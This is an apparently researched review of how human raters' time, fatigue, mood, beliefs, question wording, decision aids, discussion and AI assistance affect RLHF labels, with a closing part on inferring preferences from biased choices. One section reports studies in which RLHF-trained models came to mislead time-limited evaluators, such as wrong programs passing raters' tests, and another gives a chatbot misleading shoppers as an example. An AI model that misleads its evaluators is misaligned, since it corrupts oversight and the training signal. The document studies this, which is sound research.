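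Taking about 65% more time removed roughly 30% of the errors. The two groups were equally confident, so a developer could not have used stated confidence to find the better judgements. Forst and Glöckner also fitted several models of how people combine the experts' predictions. One family of models described most participants in both groups, which suggests that the reflective group did the same kind of thinking more carefully. If raters are similar, more time makes their labels less noisy without changing how they judge. But these participants only had to take in a small grid of plus and minus signs, and a rater comparing two long answers can miss far more.

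People may also overrate slow thinking. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks*, ran eleven studies with about 3,000 people in total, and two more with ChatGPT models. Participants read descriptions of people who solved problems by quick intuition or long reflection, and rated their reasoning from 0 to 10. They rated the slow thinkers higher even when both were described as 95% accurate. In one study, participants could bet on who would solve a problem, with a £1 bonus for a correct bet. About 77% bet on the accurate slow thinker and 22% on the accurate quick one.

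The preference persisted under a six-second deadline and an added memory task, and the ChatGPT models showed it too. De Neys and Raoelison warn that human or AI advisers could gain undeserved trust by presenting their advice as the product of long thought. Raters may likewise favour an answer because it displays a lot of reasoning, and a developer may trust labels because raters spent a long time on them, without checking whether they are more accurate.

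### Time limits and persuasive answers

Raters often judge answers from a system already trained to win their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how well people judge such a system under a time limit in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models with RLHF and paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, and could see the model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

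| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

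After the model was trained, the evaluators approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of its outputs, although barely more of them were correct. Laziness does not explain the increase, since the readers used the full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Many of those programs were wrong but passed every test the students wrote.

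This is weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people than it first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it had cut the texts so short that the model could not have worked out the correct answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the text at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

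Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used public votes, but with the full texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. When they shortened the texts again and kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. They did not rerun the human study or the other two kinds of training, and they do not dispute that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately given only part of each text, because the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either.

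Even before RLHF, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The study tried only one time limit per task, so it could not measure how much more time would have helped. However, groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the correct answers, so people with enough time could answer the questions.

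The reward model in the first row of the table learned from people who had judged without a time limit, but it did not receive the text. Giving raters more time is of little use if the reward model does not receive the information that made their judgements better.

### Fatigue in the courtroom

The best-known evidence on tired judges comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, at six minutes each, and took two breaks to eat. The share of requests they granted fell from about 65% just after a break to nearly zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65% after the next break.

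Danziger and colleagues suggested that making many decisions in a row had tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving prisoners where they were. Favourable rulings did take more work. They averaged 7.4 minutes, against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were nearly twice as long.

This explanation assumes that the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, doubted this after collecting 227 further decisions and interviewing lawyers and a parole judge. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last and were less likely to win parole. The original researchers replied that the decline remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

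*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same curve by not starting cases that look likely to run into lunch. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that will end favourably are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the others. Since 36% of all cases end favourably, only about 13% of the cases that fit will end that way. The judge postpones the longer cases until after the break, which raises the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session. Danziger and colleagues had also dropped the last 5% of cases in each session from their analysis, and Glöckner's simulations showed that this exaggerates the fall in favourable rulings.

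The effect is smaller in newer data but still present. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) covers 804 rulings from the same parole setting, including those at the end of each session. Two members of the team had worked on the original study. The chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. This is a 3.5-fold drop in the odds, compared with the 35-fold drop Glöckner calculated from the original figures. The decline held among prisoners with and without lawyers, and Meier and colleagues found little sign that it was mainly caused by judges aiming for a certain session length. They could not tell whether hunger, mood or decision fatigue was responsible.

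Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and decision-making use up a limited mental resource. Large tests have not supported it. In 2016, 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found an average effect of d = 0.04 (4% of a standard deviation), and a 2021 test in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants found d = 0.06. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. By comparison, Glöckner put the fall in the original parole data at d = 1.96. But the laboratory tasks were short, so these results don't show how a full shift affects a rater.

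The evidence on sleep is also contested. Cho, Barnes and Guanara reported in 2017 that American judges gave longer sentences just after the clocks went forward in spring, when people tend to lose sleep. In 2018 the legal scholar Holger Spamann reanalysed the sentencing records and disputed the finding. Even if the effect is real, longer sentences are not necessarily worse decisions.

Other studies that Meier and colleagues discuss suggest different kinds of harm. Students score lower on tests later in the day, which is a loss of accuracy. Judges with heavy workloads rule less consistently, which adds noise. In one study of asylum courts, judges were less likely to grant asylum earlier in the day, the opposite of the parole pattern. A developer correcting labels for fatigue therefore cannot assume that the effect has the same size, or even the same direction, as in another setting.

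Glöckner's argument also applies to rating work. If raters can choose when to stop and they put off long comparisons until after a break, the last labels of each session will come disproportionately from short items. These labels may differ from the first ones even if nobody is tired. Random assignment of items rules this out only if raters cannot put items off.

### Mood and moral judgement

Meier and colleagues also cite evidence that judges rule more harshly after their college football team loses and are less lenient on hot days. These influences are distortions, because neither the football result nor the temperature has any bearing on the case. People seem to treat their own feelings as information about whatever they are judging, which is one basis for Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that strained raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. This evidence does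 not show which mood is right for judging, or that a developer would be justified in inducing it.

Psychologists have looked for a consistent effect of reflection on moral judgement, using dilemmas in which someone can harm one person to save several. According to one theory, people intuitively reject the harm and approve of it only when deliberation overrides that intuition. In 2008 Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that a distracting task slowed people down when they approved of the harm but not when they rejected it. The distraction barely changed how many people approved.

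Bago and De Neys tested the theory in 2019 with a design like the headline experiment's, in which people answered in haste and then reconsidered. Most of those who approved of the harm after reflection had already approved of it in their hurried answer. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce distinctive responses. Researchers have also applied this assumption to moral decisions.

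More time may change some raters' moral verdicts, but nobody can predict which way the average will move. A developer therefore can't correct hurried moral labels by shifting the scores back, as would have been possible if the theory had been right. The dilemmas also have no answer key to show whether a change was an improvement.

Some people would trust a rater's quick verdict more than a slow one. Oktar and Lombrozo, in *Deciding to be authentic*, ran five experiments and found that people favour intuition over deliberation when authenticity matters. De Neys and Raoelison doubt that the preference for slow thinkers extends to romance, art or music. For example, a partner who thinks for ten minutes before answering "Do you love me?" is unlikely to seem more convincing for it. A rater asked which of two love poems is more moving might reasonably say that their first reaction should count.

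### How to tell which state is better

The headlines, programs and questions about texts in these experiments all had known answers. A developer can use the same method by mixing items with known answers into raters' normal work, assigning raters at random to conditions such as a short or a long deadline, and seeing which condition leads to fewer mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between Forst and Glöckner's two groups (87% against 91%), the developer would need about 960 independent judgements under each condition.

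The result can guide some judgements that have no answer key. If raters on a short deadline miss false statements because they do not finish reading, they will probably also miss the end of an essay or poem. But if rested raters catch more factual errors and also like jokes less, that does not mean their taste in jokes is more correct.

Whether the parole judges decided better after a break depends on the standard used to assess their rulings. Because the order of cases was largely arbitrary, Meier and colleagues could use it to estimate how early release affects prisoners. Raising the chance of parole by one percentage point reduced the chance of returning to prison by about 0.6 points. If parole should minimise reoffending, many of the refusals late in a session were mistakes, and the judges decided better just after a break. But the law also requires judges to consider how serious the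 offence was. Someone who thinks that serious offenders should serve their full sentence might prefer the stricter rulings, and the data on reoffending cannot settle that disagreement.

### Raters' working conditions and what it costs to change them

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (September 2026) reviewed the public evidence on how raters work. Vendors charge AI companies far more for the work than they pay the workers. Reports, mostly on content moderators and safety labellers, describe repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, insecure contracts and little mental health support. Some describe pressure to keep working while distressed. Public preference datasets often include the time of each label, but they rarely record breaks, workload or what the rater saw earlier.

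Keeping such records may be the cheapest improvement, because the same records are needed to correct labels for fatigue or distress afterwards. They would also show how to reduce distress. If the strain comes from other jobs, the vendor can stop assigning safety labelling and preference rating to the same people. If it comes from the conversations that raters compare, the vendor can limit how many disturbing ones each person sees in a session. Neither step requires more hours of rating, though both make scheduling harder.

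Giving readers more time is more expensive. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one, or about $2.40 for three minutes' work at the error rates before training. At that rate, 10,000 verdicts cost $24,000. Adding 15 minutes per verdict to read the text would raise the cost sixfold, to about $144,000. Asking each reader five questions about the same text would spread the reading time over five verdicts and bring the total down to about $48,000, although one person's five answers would not be fully independent.

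A paid break of ten minutes in every hour raises the wage cost of each label by 20% if raters work at the same speed in between, and by less if rest makes them faster. How much more the developer pays depends on how the vendor sets its price. If wages make up 30% of that price and the vendor passes on only the extra wages, the price rises by 6%. If the vendor keeps the same percentage margin, the price rises by the full 20%.

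How raters are paid also affects whether they use the time they are given. Someone who earns 50 cents per label and spends a minute on each makes $30 an hour. If the developer allows three minutes per label but still pays 50 cents, a rater who uses all of the time makes $10 an hour, so most will keep working at the old speed. To get slower judgements, the developer has to pay by the hour or raise the price per label.

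## Improving what the rater knows, is asked and is helped with

A rested rater with plenty of time can still give a misleading label. The rater may lack a fact that would change the verdict, or may answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Developers can reword the question, give raters more information or an AI assistant, or have them discuss the answers. Each of these can also push raters towards a particular verdict, so developers have to check whether the raters' judgments have improved or only changed.

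### Two meanings of a preference

Training a reward model requires an assumption about what people mean when they prefer one thing to another. This assumption is harder to make when a system acts over many steps, as a robot or a coding agent does, because raters may be judging either what happened or how well the system chose its actions.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied the difference with a game in which a vehicle drives around a grid. In its simplest form, each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50 and ends the game. People look at two short stretches of driving and choose one. The partial-return model assumes that they choose by the points collected along the way. The regret model assumes that they choose by how few points the driving threw away:

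regret = best total from the start − (points collected + best total still possible from the end)

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination, so its best total is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A goes three moves the wrong way and picks up three coins, each of which can be collected only once. The coins make up for the points lost on the moves, so the vehicle has 0 points, but it is now eight moves away and can finish with at most 42. Path B goes three moves towards the destination, which leaves the vehicle with −3 points but still able to finish with 45. Path A earns 3 more points than B, but it has a regret of 3 and B has none. With β at 1, the partial-return model predicts that people choose A 95% of the time, and the regret model predicts 5%.

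If raters choose B because it is the better route, an algorithm that uses the partial-return model will wrongly look for scores that make B's three moves worth more than A's, and may treat coins as something to avoid.

### Showing, training and rewording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit whichever model the algorithm used. They first taught every participant how the game awards points, then tested three interventions against control groups:

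- They displayed each path's points or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. Developers could not do this in practice, because the points are what the labels are supposed to reveal.
- They trained participants to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, with feedback on practice pairs.
- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The others asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" or "reflects better decision-making".

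The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended model.

| Intervention | Intended model | Control group | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
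| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity and training them in the same game worked for both models, but rewording the question worked only for partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the question about decision-making seemed to lower the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, though this could be chance. Another question, meant to bring out a third model that also counts good luck, moved choices significantly towards the regret model. Developers who reword a question therefore have to test the effect.

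Training did not always carry over to a new game, in which a spaceship flew to Earth and the points were different. People trained to count points kept doing so, but training in regret had no effect on people's choices. The regret group found it harder to focus (2.4 against 1.2 on a 7-point scale of difficulty) and thought they were worse at the calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a laborious calculation and then a second game exhausted them, and suggest teaching the regret model through intuition instead. Training also had less room to improve choices, since people without it already matched the regret model 73% of the time.

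These experiments were small, with nine or ten people in each training and rewording group. The researchers had removed the data of 19 of 49 participants in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment, mostly for poor understanding or inattention, so the results describe people who understood the game.

The researchers also trained reward functions on the labels and checked how well a vehicle would drive if it followed them. The interventions usually made near-optimal driving more common, even after the regret training that had failed to change people's choices in the new game. The clearest exception was partial-return training in the original game. Points collected on a three-move path reveal little about the value of finishing unless some comparisons include a path that reaches the destination early. Few of the randomly generated paths did, so raters could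 follow their instructions well and still not give the algorithm the information it needed. Adding 50 artificial comparisons that included such a path improved the results.

### Whether a better fit is a better judgement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. They asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had been trained to use, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Those trained to choose by points answered 4.2 on average, and those trained to choose by regret answered 6.3. The points group still followed its rule in three quarters of its choices.

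Their labels were therefore easier to interpret but were not better judgements of the driving. In this game, the raters could leave the choice of route to a computer, which can find the best one once it knows the points.

A developer can also change the algorithm to fit how people already choose. In the three comparisons with untrained participants and the neutral question, 69 to 73% of choices matched the regret model and 54 to 60% matched the partial return model. Using the regret model would reduce the mismatch without training anyone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that no model fits everyone, and that a developer may want a simpler model than the one people naturally follow.

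Whichever side the developer adapts, it first has to decide what to reward. Suppose a coding agent makes an untested change to a live database and nothing breaks. A rater asked about outcomes may approve, while one asked about decision-making should object. The raters agree on the facts, and more time or rest would not reconcile their labels.

Clear criteria can settle some of these ambiguities in advance. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, proposed that raters of summaries score accuracy, coverage, condensation and fluency on a six-point scale without a midpoint. Raters would start only after scoring at least ten practice summaries within a point of an expert's score. To limit the influence of length, they mention asking how good a summary is "given that it is X words long", which leaves raters to make the correction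 themselves. The proposals are sensible, but Hagendorff and Fabi did not test them.

### Judging after the consequences

A shopper who asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution may be delighted to hear that one is in stock, then discover on delivery that it lacks 8K. If the developer asks for a rating right after the conversation, the rating depends on the shopper's expectations, which the chatbot has shaped.

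In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give a rating. A second model simulates what happens after a user's purchase, without using what the chatbot said, and the evaluator then rates the whole exchange. In the researchers' simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of the purchases, while training on ratings given after seeing the simulated outcome raised both.

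Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in each way. Participants rated the conversation, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirement, and rated the conversation again. They could also return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
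| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer could not have told from the first row which chatbot was better. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is direct evidence that information about consequences changes people's ratings. However, a language model supplied the training labels, so the experiment did not test what happens when people supply labels with hindsight.

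The outcome was also easy to simulate, because a television either has 8K resolution or does not. Simulating the consequences of advice about a divorce or a career would require many more assumptions. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulation is still useful because the chatbot cannot change it through persuasion, which removes one incentive to mislead. But if the simulation consistently made expensive products look better than they are, training would still teach the chatbot to recommend them.

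### What raters believe about the system

Raters also have beliefs about the system they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road. But if the trained car will sometimes swerve, training it on that preference could send it over the edge.

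They prove a limit on the damage under simplified conditions, including noise-free preferences and training that respects all of them. If a rater misestimates the value of one action by δ, the trained system's expected total falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ, a number below 1, is the weight the system gives to each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 points can lower the total by up to 20.

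In a simulated grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the system moved at random and how often the simulated rater expected it to. Accurate expectations gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement. When the system moved at random half the time, labels based on accurate expectations led to an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels that assumed perfect control. However, when it moved at random 10% of the time, labels that assumed perfect control did better (3.1 against 1.5). Correct beliefs help overall, but in a finite set of comparisons a mistaken belief can happen to produce more useful labels.

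Before asking people to compare clips of a self-driving car, Dandekar and colleagues also showed them a video of the car either driving well or drifting across lanes and crashing. The clips showed either faster or more cautious driving, all of it legal. People who had seen the car crash favoured caution more than those who had seen it drive well. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers they were extremely confident in.

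Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. For a chatbot, this could mean telling raters that it often invents legal citations, so that they do not reward a confident answer without checking it. The choice of examples matters, because both videos changed beliefs and a developer could show either one. A random sample of the system's recent behaviour would be easier to defend.

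### Decision aids in medicine

The largest body of trials on informed preferences comes from medicine. Patient decision aids set out the decision a patient faces, explain the benefits and harms of each option, and help the patient work out which benefits and harms matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024) reviewed 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The trials covered 71 decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement, and compared the aids with usual care, which often included general information.

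Patients with decision aids scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 75% more likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. If 30 in 100 patients did so under usual care, about 53 would do so with an aid. The evidence for this match is less certain than the evidence on knowledge. Using an aid during a consultation lengthened it by about a minute and a half.

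However, patients who had the aids did not regret their decisions any less. Jordan (2024) notes in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* that no trial measured whether patients ended up with the health outcomes they preferred. The main evidence that choices improved is therefore how well they matched what patients knew and valued.

Researchers in this field chose that standard deliberately. According to *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, a good decision is one consistent with the person's informed and considered values. This definition is close to full-information accounts of well-being, although a leaflet supplies far less than full information. But if patients construct their values while using the aid, a choice can match those values because the leaflet produced both.

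Raters could use similar aids. For two answers about a medicine, an aid could list the claims that differ, mark which are true, and have the rater decide, before reading either answer, how much reassurance matters compared with completeness. The trials suggest that such an aid would teach raters the facts. They are weaker evidence that it would improve judgments made for someone else, because patients choose for themselves and have strong reasons to pay attention.

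### Discussing before deciding

Decision aids mostly inform people one at a time. Deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, add discussion. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing papers, and have them question experts and talk in small moderated groups. Participants then answer the same survey again in private, and they do not have to reach agreement.

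In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from roughly 80% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for "baby bonds", government savings accounts for newborns, fell from roughly 60% to 20%. A control group answered the same questions without attending, which helps to rule out the week's news as the cause. The design cannot separate the effects of the briefing papers, the experts and the conversation.

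In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used a similar method to ask roughly 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. Participants tended to become more positive about the effects of AI. Majorities accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations or seem human, if users know about it. Because Meta develops chatbots, how the organisers chose the briefing papers and questions deserves a close look.

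These changes are far larger than most effects of rest or time in the previous section. Their size does not show that the later opinions were better, and different briefing papers might have led people to different opinions. A developer could test this by giving different groups briefing papers written by different people and checking whether the groups' final opinions agree.

Hagendorff and Fabi warn that discussion can also produce agreement without better judgement, because people want to conform. They cite a project on summaries in which researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons before discussion and 95% afterwards. Private final votes reduce the pressure to conform, but group members still influence one another. If ten people's verdicts on an item have a correlation of 0.1 after discussion, the formula for teams of raters given earlier implies that their ten labels carry about as much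 information as five independent ones. Discussion therefore suits a small number of difficult questions, such as what the rating criteria should say, better than thousands of individual labels.

### Help from an AI system

An AI assistant can search for evidence, point out flaws or recommend a verdict on far more items than human discussion partners could. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of help improve fact-checking. Raters and an AI fact-checker judged the accuracy of the same 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of unassisted raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to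 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's work on those uncertain sentences. Showing its search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised the average rater's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters with this evidence did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and verdict brought accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right but lowered it significantly when the AI was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

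Giving raters two opposing sets of arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor harmed them, possibly because they ignored the arguments. Jain and colleagues also discuss an earlier AI critic that did better than individual people, although people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes of raters who saw the evidence brought accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the gain, because many of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unassisted raters' accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts brought it to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

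*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, in which 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting lies, unsafe plans and biased treatment. Three-person panels were right 62.5% of the time and an Anthropic Sonnet model 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. If someone could always tell which of the two to trust, accuracy would reach 78.0%.

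Two kinds of AI help failed to realise this potential. One offered raters up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other split the task into parts and filled in the ones the AI was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. With the candidate answers, panels did 7.3 points better on items the model got right, but their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong. The model was wrong on about 35% of items, so the loss (0.35 × 16.1, or 5.6 points) slightly outweighed the gain (0.65 × 7.3, or 4.7 points).

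Offering alternatives did not protect raters from the AI's mistakes. When the AI's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a lie-detection task and 16% in a task about emotional conversations. Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to the conditions at random, so some of the differences between conditions could come from differences between the raters. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with participants adopting an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

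Help from an AI can still be worthwhile when it is clearly better than the people it assists. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, and the AI did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from following good advice than they lost from following bad advice. When the labels are used to train an AI system, though, it also matters which labels are wrong. If the assistant resembles the system in training, it may make the same mistakes, and the labels will then reward mistakes that human raters were there to catch.

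### How steering would show

Average accuracy can hide steering, as it did for Shi and colleagues. The developer can detect steering with the same known-answer items used to test rest or deadlines, by comparing assisted and unassisted raters separately on the items the assistant gets right and those it gets wrong. If assisted raters do better than unassisted raters on the first set and worse on the second, they are following the assistant instead of using what it tells them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items the assistant gets wrong, the developer would need about 125 independent verdicts on those items from each group.

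Agreement and confidence are misleading here. Raters who see the same advice will agree more often even when it is wrong, which turns their separate errors into a shared bias. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, raters given the partly completed tasks were more confident. A rule that chose between human and AI verdicts by confidence then chose the human ones more often, but the combined verdicts were no more accurate.

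Questions of taste have no answer key, but the developer can vary which answer the assistant argues for. Suppose raters choose answer A 50% of the time without an assistant, 70% with one that argues for A and 35% with one that argues for B. The 35-point gap between the last two figures shows how much the verdict depends on the assistant's side. Some dependence is reasonable, because an argument may point out a real merit. To see how much is persuasion, the developer can have the assistant defend the right answer and then the wrong one on questions that do have an answer key. If raters move 20 points towards the right answer but only 3 towards the wrong one, the arguments mostly inform. If they move 20 points either way, the arguments persuade regardless of the truth.

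Some forms of help push raters' verdicts in one direction. Hagendorff and Fabi point out that a model trained to criticise summaries can only lower raters' opinions of them, because it draws attention to flaws. When raters compare two answers, criticising only one favours the other, and criticising both may favour the shorter one, which has less text to criticise. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest adding a second model that points out the summary's strengths.

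A developer can also ask raters for a verdict before and after showing them the advice, then count how many verdicts change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest recording a first judgement because it may make people rely less on the AI. The first verdict has to be careful, though, since a hasty one can make the later one worse, as it did with some of the news headlines. The developer therefore pays for two careful judgements of each item instead of one.

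## Correcting judgements after they are collected

To correct a label, a developer works out what the rater would have chosen without some error. This requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The developer uses it to infer the rater's preferences from the recorded choices. The earlier correction of the hurried rater used a very simple choice model, in which 300 extra words added 1.2 points to an answer's apparent score. Other biases need more complex models, and several models can fit the same choices equally well.

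### Working backwards from a known bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applied this reasoning to present bias, the tendency to overvalue whatever is available immediately. Someone with this bias takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. A standard formula, hyperbolic discounting, divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person prefers the $110.

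In their main example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but turns off into a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Suppose that the café is worth 10 points to her, that she discounts each step of distance with k at 1, and that she doesn't foresee how her preferences will change as she walks. With some invented distances, an observer can reason as follows:

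1. At the start, the café is 8 steps away and counts as 10/9, or 1.11. The nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps away. Alice didn't go there, so the value of a doughnut divided by 6 must be below 1.11. A doughnut is therefore worth less than 6.7 points to her.
2. Further along, the café is 3 steps away and counts as 10/4, or 2.5. The other doughnut shop is 1 step away. Alice went in, so the value of a doughnut divided by 2 must be above 2.5. A doughnut is therefore worth more than 5 points to her.

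Alice values the café more than the doughnuts, although she ended up eating doughnuts.

A real observer would not know k, or whether Alice foresees the temptation, so the algorithm considers many possible people. They differ in what they value, how strongly they discount the future, whether they expect to be tempted, which places they believe are open and how noisily they choose. For each, it calculates the probability that they would take the observed route and multiplies it by how plausible such a person was before the route was observed. It then scales the products to add up to 1, which gives the probability of each possible person given that route.

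Evans and colleagues tried this on someone who went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. An algorithm that doesn't model present bias concludes that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as random error. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to be strong support. Even firm agreement would only show that the algorithm makes the same inferences as people. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard than human guesses.

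The algorithm also treats the undiscounted value of each place as what the person really wants. Someone who thinks immediate pleasure should count for more would disagree, and we cannot tell who is right from the trips.

Researchers still use the method. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to choices made by language models. It estimates the models' preferences together with errors such as short-sighted planning, repeating earlier choices and occasional lapses.

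### Three explanations for choosing cake

Suppose that someone picks cake over fruit 80% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula with β at 1, this corresponds to a gap of 1.39 points in favour of cake. At least three explanations predict exactly this behaviour:

| Explanation | What the person prefers | How the preference becomes a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | Cake, by 1.39 points | Ordinary noisy choice |
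| Tempted fruit lover | Fruit, by 1.39 points | A pull of 2.77 points towards cake overrides the preference |
| Perverse chooser | Fruit, by 1.39 points | The person tends to choose the opposite of what they want (β is −1) |

More choices of the same kind cannot separate these explanations, just as they could not for the hurried rater's preference for length. A system that treats the person as a cake lover will serve cake, while one that treats them as a fruit lover who gave in to temptation, or as someone who picks the opposite of what they want, will serve fruit.

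Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem arises in general. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

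As a result, whatever a system does for the person, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the system's choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

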